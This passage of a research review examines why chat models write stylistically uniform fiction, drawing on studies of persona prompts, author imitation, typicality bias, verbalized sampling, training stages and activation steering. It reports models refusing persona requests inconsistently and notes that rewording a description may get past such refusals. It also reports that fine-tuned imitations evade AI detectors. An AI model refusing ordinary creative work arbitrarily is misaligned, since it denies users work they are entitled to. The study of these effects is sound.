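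Where the personas did differ, they tended to be caricatures. On a personality questionnaire, the models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully produced high and low scorers more than six standard deviations apart on a trait, when psychologists call a difference of two huge. An anxious narrator written this way would be anxious in every line. Training on role-play didn't solve the problem. A version of Llama trained on characters from literature had a weaker personal style in its self-introductions than the original (0.28 against 0.33), and two role-play versions of a larger Qwen model showed a bigger drop.

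### Imitating a particular author

An instruction such as "You are an anxious person" leaves the model to invent most of the voice. Imitating a named novelist is harder because readers can compare the result with the novelist's own writing.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They asked writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in each author's style and voice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers. It contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style by doctoral students in literature, and an outline of what should happen in the passage.

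For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. Each training example paired a request to write about that content in the author's style with the original excerpt. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers had to match.

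Two groups of readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which: 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. The paper reports these shares for the fine-tuned models. The shares for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios, using the relation between ratios and shares that holds for the fine-tuned models.

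| Readers | Judging | AI wins when prompted | AI wins when fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The commercial AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% and 0%, respectively. Neither flagged any human passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. After learning that they had preferred AI prose, many of the writers interviewed for it said the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it.

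Prompting probably didn't fail because the description was too thin, since twenty excerpts are strong evidence about who is supposed to be writing. Under pure selection, each excerpt should raise the odds of that author until the header hardly matters. Yet experts and detectors could still usually identify the models' passages. The models either failed to turn the evidence into prose or gave it too little weight against their usual style.

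The fine-tuned models succeeded with the same kind of request. Their training examples were instructions and answers, so the instruction format can't by itself prevent a model from writing in a convincing literary voice. Training a model and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of only $81 per author. Readers liked the imitations of authors who had published little about as well as those of prolific ones. If GPT-4o had been learning each style from scratch, more books should have helped. It seems more likely that the network already had much of the ability and that training made it easier to use.

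Some of the improvement came from losing general habits. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between a passage's detector score and the trained writers' dislike of it. Afterwards it accounted for about 1%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this if optimization had given GPT-4o a preference for certain prose and fine-tuning had reversed it. But fine-tuning on only one novelist's pages could also make that novelist the default author instead of the Assistant, which would remove the Assistant's clichés. Asking a model trained on one author to imitate another could separate these explanations. The training should hurt the second imitation if it created a new default author, and help if it removed a general habit.

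The comparison is uneven because the prompted passages came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model imitating 30. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't give the 20 excerpts to a base model, so the study can't show whether prompting failed because of post-training. All three models are now old, and a current model might follow the excerpts better.

Unlike the trained writers, general readers slightly preferred the prompted passages to human ones on quality. They also agreed with one another far less than the trained writers did. This fits the suspicion that models learned some of their habits from raters without literary training.

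### Opinions, villains and refusals

A narrator's attitude is part of the voice, and a persona prompt may fail to change it. Xiao and colleagues asked models with assigned personas to rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. The assigned political outlook accounted for at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. Many of the scenarios may have nothing to do with politics, which could explain the low figure. But on one socially sensitive question, the most conservative and the most liberal personas of a Qwen model both clustered on the middle answer, which is harder to explain.

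Those personas answered, but not in character. A refusal is a different kind of failure because it produces no story, and so no evidence about the range of voices the model could have used. A model that declines to write as a murderer may be following a safety rule, while one that agrees but has the murderer keep apologizing has failed to write in the murderer's voice. Diversity scores can hide this difference, since ten identical refusals can score the same as ten identical stories.

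Luz de Araujo and Roth found that refusals depended on the persona in ways that were hard to justify. Models refused at very different rates for descriptions that meant the same thing, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person". They also consistently refused some demographic groups more often than others. A writer who gets a refusal might therefore succeed by rewording the description without changing the character. Refusals explained little of the lost steerability that Dierking and colleagues measured.

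Anthropic and OpenAI both intend their models to write in more than one voice. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wants the model to be skilled at adopting other voices and personas on request, like a good actor, while its underlying values and personality stay constant. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treated the assistant's tone as a default that developers and users could change. The uniformity of chat fiction is therefore probably a side effect of training. But Anthropic's requirement that the personality stay constant could contribute to it. Although a kind actor can play a villain without showing that kindness, a model that learns to keep its personality in every role might let its own show.

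### Raters' taste for typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a cause of narrowing that doesn't depend on who is speaking. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters choosing between two equally good answers may pick the more conventional one, a preference the paper calls typicality bias. Preference optimization will then push the model towards conventional text.

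They model the reward for a text as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of the probability that a base model assigns it. A positive α means that raters like probable text more than its quality warrants. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters found the more typical answer more helpful even when it was no more correct.

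Putting this reward into the usual optimization formula gives

tuned(text | prompt) ∝ base(text | prompt)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

This β is the inverse of the one in the earlier formula, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure. When many texts are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent γ matters. Any γ above 1 makes common texts more common and rare ones rarer, much as a lower sampling temperature does.

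For example, if the four narrators of the boat story tell it equally well and γ is 3, the explainer's share rises from 40% to 64%, while the brother's falls from 30% to 27%, the neighbour's from 20% to 8% and the aunt's from 10% to 1%. The explainer gains only because he was already the most common. If the brother had started at 40%, he would have gained instead, even though he doesn't resemble a helpful assistant.

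Typicality bias could also explain why assigned personas become caricatures, since a request for an anxious person would bring out the most typical anxious person. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more preference data wouldn't remove the bias, because the additional raters would share it. But the bias doesn't easily explain why models write ornate metaphors, which are improbable text almost by definition. For that, raters would also have to like showy phrases. HelpSteer's ratings also cover general requests, and the bias may be stronger or weaker for fiction.

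### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If asking for one story brings out the most typical one, a different kind of request might bring out others. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses at once, each with a stated probability, and call this verbalized sampling. They reason that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, while the most typical answer to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a range of jokes similar to the range in the training data. One version of the prompt asks only for unlikely responses, with probabilities below 0.10.

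Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of ordinary requests across poems, stories and jokes. For poems by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO, ordinary prompting kept 24% of the base model's diversity and verbalized sampling kept 67%. A model used as a judge rated the poems comparable in quality. Larger models gained more variety than smaller ones and lost less quality.

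Zhang and colleagues' annotators also noticed the difference. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), using a definition of diversity suited to each kind of writing.

| | One response per request | Five responses as a list | Five responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

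Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the improvement depended on asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on simple questions with many correct answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, and sometimes worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the best verbalized version covered 87% and the best plain request 93%. Such questions resemble the jokes more than the stories, since short answers are easy for a model to avoid repeating.

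These results are evidence against the strong form of the persona explanation, in which a model writing as the Assistant can write in only one way. The published prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant" and uses the ordinary chat template, yet the range widens. A defender of the persona explanation could reply that the request changes the Assistant's job from writing a story to reporting what other people might write. Even then, the Assistant can supply such stories when asked in the right way, so its identity alone doesn't set the limit. The explanation would have to be about how the Assistant responds to an ordinary request for a story.

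Verbalized sampling also helped models play human users. Zhang and colleagues gave models descriptions of the participants in a real experiment and had them play those people as a persuader asked them to donate to a children's charity. Choosing each reply from several candidates brought the spread of donations closer to the human one and made the simulated participants resist more and change their minds more often. GPT-4.1 matched a small Llama model fine-tuned on the human replies. The simulated participants' style remained less human than their behaviour, because they still wrote more complex sentences than the real ones.

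The sample stories in the paper show a similar split. Given the opening words "Without a goodbye," the ordinary prompt produced three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from an old friend, a lone traveller watching the last star go out, and a disc jockey who collapses in the middle of a song. The plots have little in common, and two of the three are told in the first person. But all three build up to a moment by listing what it lacked. The friend's email has no apology and no good wishes, the star goes out without an explosion, and the music stops with "Not a fade-out, not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence". The stories about Elara do the same, listing the absence of a note or a hurried text before describing the silence.

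## Which training step narrows the range

Developers of a few open models publish copies saved after each stage of training, so researchers can give every copy the same story prompts and see which stages reduce the variety. If the chat format confines a model to writing as the Assistant, most of the loss should come during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives the assistant header its meaning. If judges' preferences narrow the network, the loss should continue during preference optimization. Studies have found both patterns, but neither is enough to identify a single cause, partly because other chat models write many of the example answers used in SFT.

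### Stories and style at each stage

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that a model's outputs varied less after RLHF than after SFT, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) studied creative tasks in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Karouzos and colleagues cite that paper as tracing the loss of variety to the stage that trains on rewards.

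Peeperkorn and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for longer stories. They followed two seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo and OLMo 2, through training, using their 53 Reddit premises and the first 20 tokens of human stories. Variety fell at SFT and again at DPO, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed it little. The drop was steepest at DPO on two measures that pool the stories from all the prompts: MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text match, and recall, the share of human stories that lie close to at least one model story in an embedding space.

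Precision, the share of model stories that lie close to a human one, was higher for chat models than for base models. A chat model's stories are thus more likely to resemble something a person might have posted on Reddit, but they cover less of what people actually posted. The SFT and DPO copies both received their prompts in the chat template, so the drop at DPO can't come from introducing the template. DPO may still have strengthened the template's association with the Assistant.

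Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried to recover some of the variety by mixing a chat model with its base model as it writes. Their method scores each possible next token x as

γ log p_chat(x) + (1 − γ) log p_base(x)

and considers only the tokens that make up the top 95% of the chat model's probability. They set γ to 0.5. If the chat model is the base model multiplied by exp(β × r), as in the formula for reward-based training, an equal mix of the two over whole texts gives the base model multiplied by exp(β × r / 2). The method therefore roughly halves the optimization pressure without retraining. Variety rose in four of the five models while precision held steady, but the gains were modest, since the method can't choose a word that the chat model has nearly ruled out. In Llama 3.1, the variety of word sequences fell. Even a larger gain would not have identified the cause, because the mix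 also halves the effect of any evidence about the author that only the chat model takes from the header.

Variety also declines step by step outside fiction. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how surprising each new answer is, given the answers before it. OLMo 2's score on general requests fell at SFT, at DPO and at the final reinforcement learning stage.

The most relevant evidence on style comes from the endings that Li and colleagues had OLMo 32B write for published stories, because they analyzed the endings with an embedding trained to disregard content. The table gives their results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

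| Training stage | Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | Distance from human style (0 = same distribution) | Variance of style among five endings to one opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 0.25 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.53 | about 0.4 |
| Verifiable rewards | 0.52 | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

Endings to different stories became more alike mostly during SFT, while the five endings to a single story kept most of their variety until DPO. SFT may have made the model take its style less from the story it was given, and DPO may then have narrowed the style it used instead. The chat template may account for much of the change at SFT, because the base model received only the raw story. But the template was the same before and after DPO, so the change at that stage has to come from training.

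The base model's style varied six times as much across stories as the human authors' did, so a chat model needn't match its range. Some of the variation lost at SFT was probably erratic writing. The base model also exaggerated emotion. A classifier labelled about 47% of its sentences as showing conflict, compared with 20% in the human endings and 7.5% in the fully trained model's. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model to 45% in the fully trained model, compared with 29% in the human endings.

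Li and colleagues consider whether this is just what a good editor does to an excitable writer. They reject the idea because training moved the model past the human level, and because the trained model matches the emotion and style of the professionally edited *New Yorker* stories least. They also argue that the final model is further from human writing than the base model. Their rounded figures don't support this for emotion, since the final model is closer to the human level on conflict and about equally far from it on neutral sentences. Still, an editor would be unlikely to give stories from three very different sources nearly the same style, as this training did.

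They also cite a 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring names, settings and professions in model stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. Preference data would account for the stock names, which the Assistant's helpfulness can't explain.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of training stages, using 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three lines of training that started from it.

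The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed. The Instruct line answers directly. It started from the Think line's SFT model and had further SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then had its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following precise instructions or a general mixture of tasks.

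The 15 tests covered summaries, code, reasoning, general instructions, questions on which people's values differ, and stories. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, each stage removed or restored on average.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
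|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

On average, nearly all of the Think line's loss of range came at SFT, while the Instruct line lost a good deal at DPO too. The Instruct line's result was different on story prompts from WritingPrompts.

| Model | Embedding distance | Effective number of stories out of 16 | How often a judge preferred its story to the base model's |
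|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | n/a |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 97% |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93% |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 97% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97% |
| RL-Zero, six models | 0.523 to 0.546 | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49% to 55% |

On stories, both lines had lost about half of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT (56% for Think and 49% for Instruct). DPO removed only another 6% and 9%. The Instruct line inherited its loss from the Think line, and its own SFT stage recovered some of it, raising the distance from 0.240 to 0.276. Across all the tests, retraining on more varied sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but only 12% on stories.

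This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which DPO caused most of the loss of variety in stories. The two studies used the same collection of premises but different generations of OLMo, trained on different examples. Peeperkorn and colleagues also gave the models the start of a human story. They found the sharpest drop on measures that pool all the prompts, whereas the Olmo 3 figures compare stories written for a single prompt. The stage that removes the most variety therefore depends on the training data and the measure.

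The fall from 6.9 effective stories to 2.6 probably overstates the loss of usable range. The Olmo 3 base model scored very low for variety of word sequences on these prompts, which suggests it often repeated itself, and the researchers let it run for up to 32,768 tokens. Sixteen stories can look diverse because they break down in different ways. The trained models' stories may also have done better with the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, largely because they were complete. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's decisions as supplementary.

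On tests with checkable answers, diversity can drop because the model gives fewer wrong answers or because its correct answers become more alike. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Stories have no correct answers, so readers would have to remove the failed ones before a similar calculation could be done.

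The surviving stories from the trained models still differed in their particulars, although they were much more alike in overall meaning than the base model's. The researchers matched sentences by position in pairs of stories, and a classifier judged whether each pair of sentences agreed, disagreed or had no bearing on each other. A score above 1 means that more pairs disagreed than agreed. The base model scored 1.16, the final Think model 1.12 and the final Instruct model 1.02.

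Karouzos and colleagues name the software they used to generate the answers but not the prompt format each model received. If the SFT models got a chat template and the base model didn't, some of the loss at SFT comes from the template. As a rough guide to the size of that effect, Yun and colleagues found that removing the template raised embedding distance on WritingPrompts by 0.09 to 0.12 in the five ready-made models. The loss by the end of SFT in Olmo 3 was 0.26 to 0.30. The studies used different models and settings, but the template alone seems unlikely to explain a loss that large.

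### Why so much disappears at SFT

The large loss of range at SFT fits the persona explanation, since millions of examples at that stage show one helpful character answering every request. RL-Zero models never saw those examples and kept their range.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest instead that the range narrows because the examples came from too few sources. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, and two related teachers cover only a small part of what a base model can write. The comparison between Think and Instruct mostly supports this. Both lines learned from an assistant's answers, so a shared assistant character can't explain why the one with more teachers had much more diversity after SFT. The difference was small on stories, though, so the number of teachers may matter less for fiction, or the additional teachers may write fiction much like the original two.

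In a smaller experiment, SFT also narrowed stories when the examples came from a single teacher. *Generating Storytelling Images with Rich Chains-of-Reasoning* (2025) trained several Llama and Qwen models on 2,000 examples written by GPT-4.1. SFT was more likely than DPO to reduce the diversity of the models' stories.

These teachers are themselves post-trained models, so GPT-4's examples reflect what its own training rewarded, including the tastes of the people who rated its answers. A new model can learn those tastes by imitation before its own preference optimization begins. A loss of range during SFT is therefore weak evidence against the optimization explanation, because some of the optimization may have happened earlier, when another company trained the teacher. Testing this would require SFT on stories by many human authors, with the same chat template and number of examples. If the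 range still collapsed, the format or the assistant's role would be the more likely cause. Tulu-3-8B-SFT still showed a template gap without having been through preference optimization, but that doesn't show whether the cause was inherited tastes, the format or the role.

The order of the stages also affects how large each loss appears. In the boat story, suppose that SFT multiplies the patient explainer's weight by 20 and preference optimization multiplies it by 20 again. The effective number of narrators falls from 3.6 to 1.4 after SFT and to 1.03 after preference optimization. SFT then accounts for 86% of the fall, even though both stages multiplied the weight by the same factor. In the Olmo 3 stories, the fall from the base model to the end of SFT makes up 93% of the total drop in effective stories for Think and 86% for Instruct. These figures don't show that DPO had a weaker push than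 SFT, because little variety remained for DPO to remove.

Karouzos and colleagues give a similar explanation for DPO's small effect in the Think line. They suggest that when a model has already narrowed, the chosen and rejected answers both lie near its usual output, so DPO has little difference to learn from. The difference is larger in a model that still varies, which may be why the Instruct line lost much more diversity at DPO on average, yet finished at almost the same level as the Think line.

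Reinforcement learning hardly changed how RL-Zero wrote fiction. None of its rewards concerned creative writing, and the judge rated its stories favorably about as often as the base model's. RL-Zero would have been strong evidence for the persona explanation if its training had rewarded stories without narrowing their range.

RL-Zero's answers did narrow on some other tasks. The version with general rewards kept 97% of the base model's diversity on stories but only 49% on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, where the judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77% of the time. Training can therefore reduce the variety of open-ended answers without SFT on an assistant's answers. Some of the Alpaca loss may again be the removal of failed answers, and rewarding good answers could itself teach a model to act as an assistant. Rewarding a base model directly for its stories would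 show whether fiction narrows in the same way.

The Think models write out a plan before each answer, which might itself restrict the answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block, so that the model had to answer immediately. This restored no diversity on most of the tests. Contrary to their conclusion that it restored none on any task, the final Think model's distance on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones 38% of the time with reasoning but only 13% without it, so much of the added variety may have been error.

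Stories changed less. Their distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245, closing about 13% of the gap to the base model, and their quality fell only slightly. Written reasoning may lead the model towards a few familiar plots, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest, but most of the narrowing remained without it. The test inserted an empty reasoning block but kept the chat template, so the template could still be a cause.

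### Losing the ability to take the other side

Comparisons of training stages usually measure what a model writes when the prompt doesn't specify an author. But a user who asks for a rambling aunt as narrator needs a model that can depart from its default. In the experiment by Dierking and colleagues, one-sided training damaged this ability. The experiment tested values, mostly by multiple choice, so its detailed results suggest what might happen to narrators but aren't direct evidence about prose.

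The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of the six value dimensions, making twelve runs. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of the other questions, out of training. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right answer for each side when told to take it. Before training, Llama 3.1 passed this test on 88% of the held-out questions. After 48 of the roughly 1,400 SFT updates it passed on 27%, and by the end on 0.9%. At that point its default answer was always on the trained side. The results were nearly the same for work and family questions, which were not included in the training.

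In DPO, β had little effect on the default but a large effect on steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. At the weakest pressure, β = 0.5, the model could still follow both instructions on more than 80% of questions, but at β = 20 it could do so on fewer than 25%. If narrators behave similarly, two chat models could write the same kind of story by default and still differ greatly in how well they write as the aunt when asked.

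The RLHF runs also show that training can turn a majority preference into a nearly universal one. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, as if a quarter of the raters disagreed. At the highest β, the model still chose the majority's side 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous raters. With a 55 to 45 split, it chose that side 70% of the time. If raters preferred tidy endings in three out of four comparisons of stories, a model could learn to write them almost always. Training could exaggerate the effect of typicality bias in the same way.

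The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much steerability would be lost in prose. A judge rated how well Llama 3.1, answering in its own words, followed instructions to take the side opposed by its training, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. After SFT, its average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. It still argued for the requested side, but less strongly, even though it almost never chose that side's answer from a list. The RLHF versions also became less steerable in free text, but here the loss increased with the length of training, and the models trained at higher β ended up somewhat more steerable than those trained at low β. In a further test of SFT on political survey questions, multiple-choice steerability fell only from 46% to 31%.

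The scoring is also a problem. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A and B, but after RLHF the models put on average only 13% to 41% of their probability on those two letters. The RLHF percentages therefore describe a choice the models would seldom have made on their own. The SFT result is more reliable because it also held in the six runs where the two letters had at least 80% of the probability.

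Steerability fell along with recognition, the ability to tell which of two answers expresses a described outlook. In tests by Dierking and colleagues, Llama 3.1 recognized the right answers for both sides on 76% of questions before SFT and 11% after. Training on recognition questions alone raised recognition to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the model's default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Free-text answers also became easy to steer again, but about 13% of them were no longer usable. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between closely related tasks.

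Researchers could run a similar test on fiction by describing the aunt, showing a model two passages and asking which one she wrote, then repeating the question after each training stage. If the model became worse at both identifying her passages and writing as her, the damage would resemble the loss in this experiment, and practice at telling narrators apart might repair some of it. If it still identified her passages easily but wrote her badly, the cause would more likely be how the Assistant performs other characters, or a rewarded habit that affects all of them. Current chat models can describe many authors' styles competently, so a complete loss of recognition is unlikely, but choosing between two similar narrators is harder than describing a famous author's style.

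The experiment doesn't show whether the lost answers would come back without the chat format, because the training prompts for the open models and the main tests all used chat templates. One-sided training could have tied a set of values to the template or changed the network in every context. Either could make it harder to elicit the other side by asking for it.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to protect variety during training. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximizes reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. In the best solution, for a text y that expresses perspective s,

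new(y) = tuned(y) × new share of s / tuned share of s

where "tuned" is the model that ordinary reward training would produce. The method changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the texts within it as ordinary training would have made them. In early experiments with two pairs of value dimensions, it moved a model's answers closer to the chosen proportions on one dimension while increasing reward on the other. Applied to the boat story, it could have the aunt narrate a quarter of the versions. But if training had already raised the share of her stories that end with a lesson from 10% to 69%, 69% of them would still end that way.

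## What the network represents when it writes as someone else

To investigate whether a model is still playing the Assistant when it writes a story, researchers can record the network's internal activity as it writes, then alter that activity and see how the text changes. The finished story isn't enough to tell, because judges' tastes could give any narrator the same habits. In the models studied so far, the Assistant has a recognizable pattern of internal activity. This pattern weakens when a user asks for a particular authorial voice, and most of it is missing when the model tells a story. But pushing a model away from the Assistant has not produced a wide range of voices.

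### Activations, directions and features

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. After each layer, the token's state is a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. If activations lie further along some direction when the text is sad, that direction carries information about sadness.

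The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations over texts that have a property and subtract the average over texts that don't. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a version of this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.

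Recording activations can show that a direction accompanies a property, but not that it affects the text. To test for an effect, researchers steer the model by replacing its activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their directions from fictional characters, but steering with them also changed which activities the Assistant preferred. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity's description raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, while the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. The network therefore seems to use the same emotional representations for invented characters and for the Assistant.

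A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without anyone naming the properties in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions dⱼ and approximates each set of activations as

h ≈ b + Σ fⱼ dⱼ

where b is a constant and nearly all the strengths fⱼ are zero. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts in which it is active and from the effects of steering with it.

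A related tool, the crosscoder, compares a chat model with its base model. It gives each feature one strength shared by both models but a separate direction in each, so a feature whose base-model direction shrinks to zero appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most such features in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model were artefacts of the usual training method. A better method left features that really were specific to the chat model, including some for refusals, false information, personal questions and the tokens of the chat template. None of these examples is a manner of writing, but Minder and colleagues examined one layer of a very small model and weren't looking for prose style.

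### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant persona in three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and used another model to help write five system prompts for each. Each chat model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. They dropped the answers in which the model didn't take on the role, then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the rest to get what they call a role vector.

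They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Roles such as bard, ghost and bohemian were at one end of the first component, and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The roles' positions along this component were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

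When the models answered the same questions with no role, as the default Assistant, their average activations lay close to the consultant's end of the first component, 3% of the range from the edge. They were much nearer the middle on the next nine components. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average across all roles the model fully played. This axis points in broadly the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

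The roles most similar to the default Assistant included generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. "Poet" was among the five least similar roles in both Gemma and Qwen, and Qwen's five also included pirate and comedian. In Qwen, "transparent" was one of the traits at the Assistant's end of the axis, while "enigmatic" and "dramatic" were at the other end. This supports the premise that the Assistant is a helpful explainer. But the poet's vector comes from answers to questions, such as how the poet views people who take credit for others' work. A real poet might answer such questions plainly and use poetic language only in poems, so the vector may reflect how a stereotypical poet talks more than how anyone writes.

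The vectors may also reflect vocabulary more than character. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the emotion study using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Averages of these vectors could still identify the emotion in a story, even on new topics and when the writer had avoided naming it. A story about a grieving character contains many words associated with grief. Role vectors are also averages over text, and a bard uses different words from a consultant. The criticism doesn't apply to steering, which tests how a direction changes the network's output.

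The same problem affects one of two tests of whether the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's answers through Gemma's base model and repeated the analysis. The two models' vectors for each role had a similarity above 0.99, and their first components had a similarity of 0.93. This shows that pretraining is enough for a network to distinguish a consultant's talk from a bard's. But both models were processing the same words, which would make their activations similar anyway.

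The second test, which used steering, provides better evidence. The researchers added the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. When the opening was about personality, the speakers became more friendly and helpful, and those in Llama's completions called themselves creative, curious or open-minded less often. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from human types the base model could already represent, as the persona selection model proposes, and in Llama at least, those types were not especially creative.

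Even if the axis represents character accurately, it may miss much of literary voice. All the components of persona space together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across 18,777 ordinary Assistant responses. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest contains information about content and syntax. Persona space might explain more of the variation across stories by different narrators, since these responses all came from one character. Still, a single axis is unlikely to capture a novelist's style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) steers with several style directions instead of one.

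### Editing help and authorial voices

Lu and colleagues also tracked the three models along the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Conversations about coding and writing mostly stayed in the Assistant's range, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved away from it. The paper's example of a user in the writing conversations is a magazine editor who wants synonyms and shorter sentences. A model can do this kind of work as a helpful assistant, so these conversations provide little evidence about storytelling.

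Requests for a specific authorial voice, however, were among the messages followed by the least Assistant-like replies. The researchers analysed 15,000 user messages and found that a message's content was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall on the axis. One user asked for a text to feel rougher and more ironic, with a hint of spiritualism. Another, whom Anthropic quotes in its summary of the research, complained that a draft was too clean and "sounds like a tweet". By contrast, a request to make a draft less "buzzwordy" kept the model near the Assistant. Gemma drifted somewhat in the writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular voices. Llama was more stable on writing than on any other subject.

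These conversations all took place inside the chat format, yet an ordinary sentence from the user can still move a model away from the Assistant's end of the axis. This is evidence against the strictest persona explanation, in which the same character writes every text in the assistant's turn. But a reply's position is an average over its tokens, and ironic prose about spirits might score as less Assistant-like because of its vocabulary. The study also didn't measure how distinctive the prose was, and a model can move away from the Assistant without writing convincingly as another author.

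### Steering away from the Assistant

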